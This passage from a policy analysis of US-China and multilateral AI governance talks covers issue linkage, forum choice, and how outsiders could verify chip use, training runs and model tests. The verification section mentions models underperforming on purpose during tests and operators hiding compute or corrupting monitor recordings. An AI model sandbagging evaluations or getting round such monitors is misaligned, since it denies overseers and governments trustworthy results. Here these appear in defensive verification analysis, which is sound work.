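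The same talks also produced two easy agreements in September 1971, eight months before the two sides finished the main texts. One covered warning each other of nuclear accidents, and the other covered moving the hotline to satellites. Small agreements and hard bargaining can therefore proceed together. Nobody can show that the 1963 hotline led to the missile talks, and reconnaissance satellites and the growth of the Soviet arsenal probably did more to bring those talks about.

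The formula gives a rough estimate of the harm from delay. Suppose that biological harm is spread evenly over the ten years and that finishing the incident channel first delays the biological agreement by two years. The agreement would then avert a fifth less harm. To make up for that, the trust gained from the channel would have to raise the chance of a biological agreement from 40% to 50%, which is a large effect to expect from a communication channel. But the delay is avoidable if technical staff set up the channel while a different team works on DNA screening. Delay does the most harm when a decision is irreversible, as when a developer releases the weights of a dangerous model.

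### Linking issues or keeping them apart

In *Negotiation arithmetic*, Sebenius (1983) treats the list of issues as something negotiators choose. Adding or removing an issue can create joint gains that open a zone of possible agreement, a set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also let one side use its power to extract gains, or eliminate the zone.

Suppose that DNA screening is worth +5 to the United States and −1 to a group of developing countries, which would bear costs and see little benefit. Help with laboratories and computing is worth −2 to the United States and +4 to the developing countries. Neither proposal would pass alone, because each leaves one side worse off, but together they give both sides +3. If China then demands an end to chip controls as a condition of joining, and the United States values that at −10, the package is worth −7 to the United States, and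 there is no zone of possible agreement unless chip controls are taken off the agenda.

The offer of access that raised the biological score from 4.0 to 6.0 is a useful link, provided the help is safe. Help that spread dangerous skills and increased biological harm by more than about 2% would cancel the gain. Training in laboratory safety or computing time for weather forecasts would easily stay below that threshold, but unrestricted tools for designing proteins might exceed it.

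All-or-nothing packages do much worse than separate agreements. If the four agreements in the table succeeded or failed independently, the chance of getting all of them would be 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 1.4%. The package would avert 0.4 units of expected harm, compared with 10.7 for four separate agreements. Linkage is meant to change those chances, but it would have to raise the chance of the whole package to about 37% to match separate agreements.

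Washington and Beijing already link issues in trade. According to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026), Beijing has tied larger farm purchases to the planned mutual tariff cuts. The two governments can carry out that bargain in steps, so each can stop if the other does. Tying incident warnings to chip sales would work less well, because if one government withholds a warning to gain leverage, its rival may mistake an accident for an attack.

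Sebenius adds that changing the list of issues can unintentionally complicate negotiations and raise bargaining costs. A chair rarely knows what each item is worth to each party, and the parties have reasons to exaggerate.

### Which forum for which issue

Two governments have one bilateral relationship to manage, the 15 members of the Security Council have 105, and the 193 members of the UN have 18,528. Touval notes in *Multilateral Negotiation* that many people consider talks among many parties over many issues cumbersome, but that governments still accept them as an effective way to settle things. Countries also bargain in groups, which keeps the number of relationships manageable.

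*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) says that the G7 and the OECD can move faster on technical standards, while the UN has legitimacy because it includes everyone. Camelli and de Mooij want the Dialogue to deliver a roadmap with six annexes, on subjects from frontier-model testing to AI in public administration. This seems too much for a two-day annual meeting that, as they explain, does not negotiate texts and received no new money from the UN's regular budget. The Dialogue is better suited to capacity-building, where most governments want to take part and donors can make offers without a treaty.

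DNA screening needs the cooperation of the countries where suppliers operate. These countries can start as a small group and later ask the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse the rules. Technical institutes are better suited than foreign ministries to shared model tests. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that an international network of AI safety institutes oversee audits of any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. A network without Chinese testers would leave out the main rival of the American developers.

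The incident channel should start between Washington and Beijing, because they are the most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Other countries should be able to join later, since a bilateral channel would not have warned Australia about the agent in its health data portal.

Military officers need to be involved in making rules for nuclear warning software, and unofficial talks can help prepare those rules. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told NPR, in the report KPBS republished, that people speak more candidly in such talks because they don't have to reach a public consensus. Scott Kennedy of CSIS cautioned that such talks depend on government support, and some participants find the Trump administration less engaged than its predecessors.

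Chip access fits best in trade talks, where the United States has already suspended one export control as part of a deal with China. Discussing it in a UN forum would probably lead to speeches but no agreement. Camelli and de Mooij warn that a debate over technological sovereignty would deepen the divisions between blocs and distract the Dialogue from shared problems.

Governments also choose forums to gain influence. Xi used the Asia-Pacific summit of November 2025 to promote his proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to make AI a "public good". Dawn's *China’s Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* describes the proposal as part of an effort to present China as an alternative to the United States. A country that accepts a forum may also be accepting its host's priorities.

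### What outsiders can verify

| Issue | What others can count | What they can test | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse | DNA suppliers and DNA-printing machines | Models, and screening (with harmless test orders) | That no secret laboratory exists |
| Nuclear command | Almost nothing relevant | How officers respond in a joint exercise | What software the command posts use |
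| Cyberattack and loss of control | Warnings received, against the victims' own records | How well developers isolate dangerous tests | That a government has passed on every warning it owed |
| Chip access | Chips, data centres and energy use | Whether a declared training run gives the same result when repeated | That no small or hidden site exists |

Counting works best for new chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that governments could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, because so few companies can make them. Chips already in use are harder to find. Public sources link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. After further tracing, on the order of a million might remain unaccounted for.

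Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that unconcealed sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100s, but that nobody can rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000. The lower figure is based on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

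If we estimate training times as before, 10,000 H100s could repeat a run the size of GPT-4's in about two months, and 100,000 could repeat one the size of Grok 4's in about five. A single well-hidden building could therefore defeat a ceiling on training. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

Inside a known data centre, inspectors need to learn what the chips are doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely separate ways to check:

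- security features built into the chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signals such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The last three are available now, although nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. The technical methods still need secure hardware that both sides trust, tamper-proof enclosures and ways to detect falsified records.

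Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since tested a monitor that compares a single chip's electric current with recordings of permitted work. The monitor caught all 188 periods of hidden training in its main test, typically within three seconds. But it can fail without warning if the operator corrupts those recordings, and nobody has shown that the method works across thousands of chips. Measuring how much computing took place is harder than recognising its type. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that power readings alone constrain the amount only weakly.

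*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspection of data centres can often replace verification methods that engineers have not yet perfected. But governments might not use a right to inspect. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, but none has ever done so, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026).

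Limits on research would be much harder to check than limits on large training runs. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing power for about half of the new methods behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known technique can reliably find clusters that small.

Testing a model raises the problem of secrecy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a data centre whose equipment both sides have inspected. A company could have its model tested there, and the other government would see only the agreed results. Inspectors would still need to know that the company had submitted the model it actually uses, and that the model was not underperforming on purpose. Baker and colleagues add that even a verified test score doesn't prove that the rule behind it addresses the danger.

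States can declare their nuclear command procedures, but others mostly cannot verify them. Harack and colleagues expect that five years of serious effort could make rules on data-centre computing verifiable, but they rate the prospects for AI-enabled weapons as only "limited" even then. They do not rate nuclear command software separately, but it is at least as secret as those weapons. The c of 0.7 in the nuclear row therefore relies on each military wanting to avoid a false alarm of its own.

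Better verification could do the most for a chip deal. If it raised compliance from 50% to 90%, chips would rank first with a 19% chance of agreement, instead of the 33% needed now. Better verification might also make agreement more likely. Baker and colleagues suggest that if exporters could verify how buyers use their chips, governments could replace some country-wide bans with narrower rules.

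### How an agenda fails

An agenda can fail because it has too many items. The UN Dialogue in July 2026 had 163 delegations and lasted two days. With six hours of meetings a day, each delegation could have spoken for a little over four minutes on all subjects combined. An early sign of trouble is an item that stays on the programme although no government has offered to draft a text for it.

An agenda can also fail because one government refuses to discuss one issue, such as accidents, until it gets its way on another, such as chips. The early sign would be a cancelled technical meeting. The US-China trade truce expires in January 2027. If the staff working on the incident channel keep meeting after a new round of chip or mineral restrictions, the two governments have kept the issues separate. If the meetings stop, organisers should move the accident talks to a lower level or a different forum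 before the dispute spreads further.

Some pledges are popular because they require nothing of their signatories. A simple check is to ask each signatory what it will start or stop doing the following month. The incident channel has not yet passed this check. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end of the line. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent did not say whether the channel was working, according to VOA. Published answers to Wu's questions would be a good sign.

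The last danger is a text that grants rights but postpones duties, instead of pairing them as the Non-Proliferation Treaty does. If a draft on AI promises every country access to models and computing power but leaves testing and incident reporting to a future working group, the countries that want access will have little reason to agree to those duties later. Negotiators can avoid this by releasing the benefits in stages, for example by giving a country more computing time after it sets up a body to receive incident reports.
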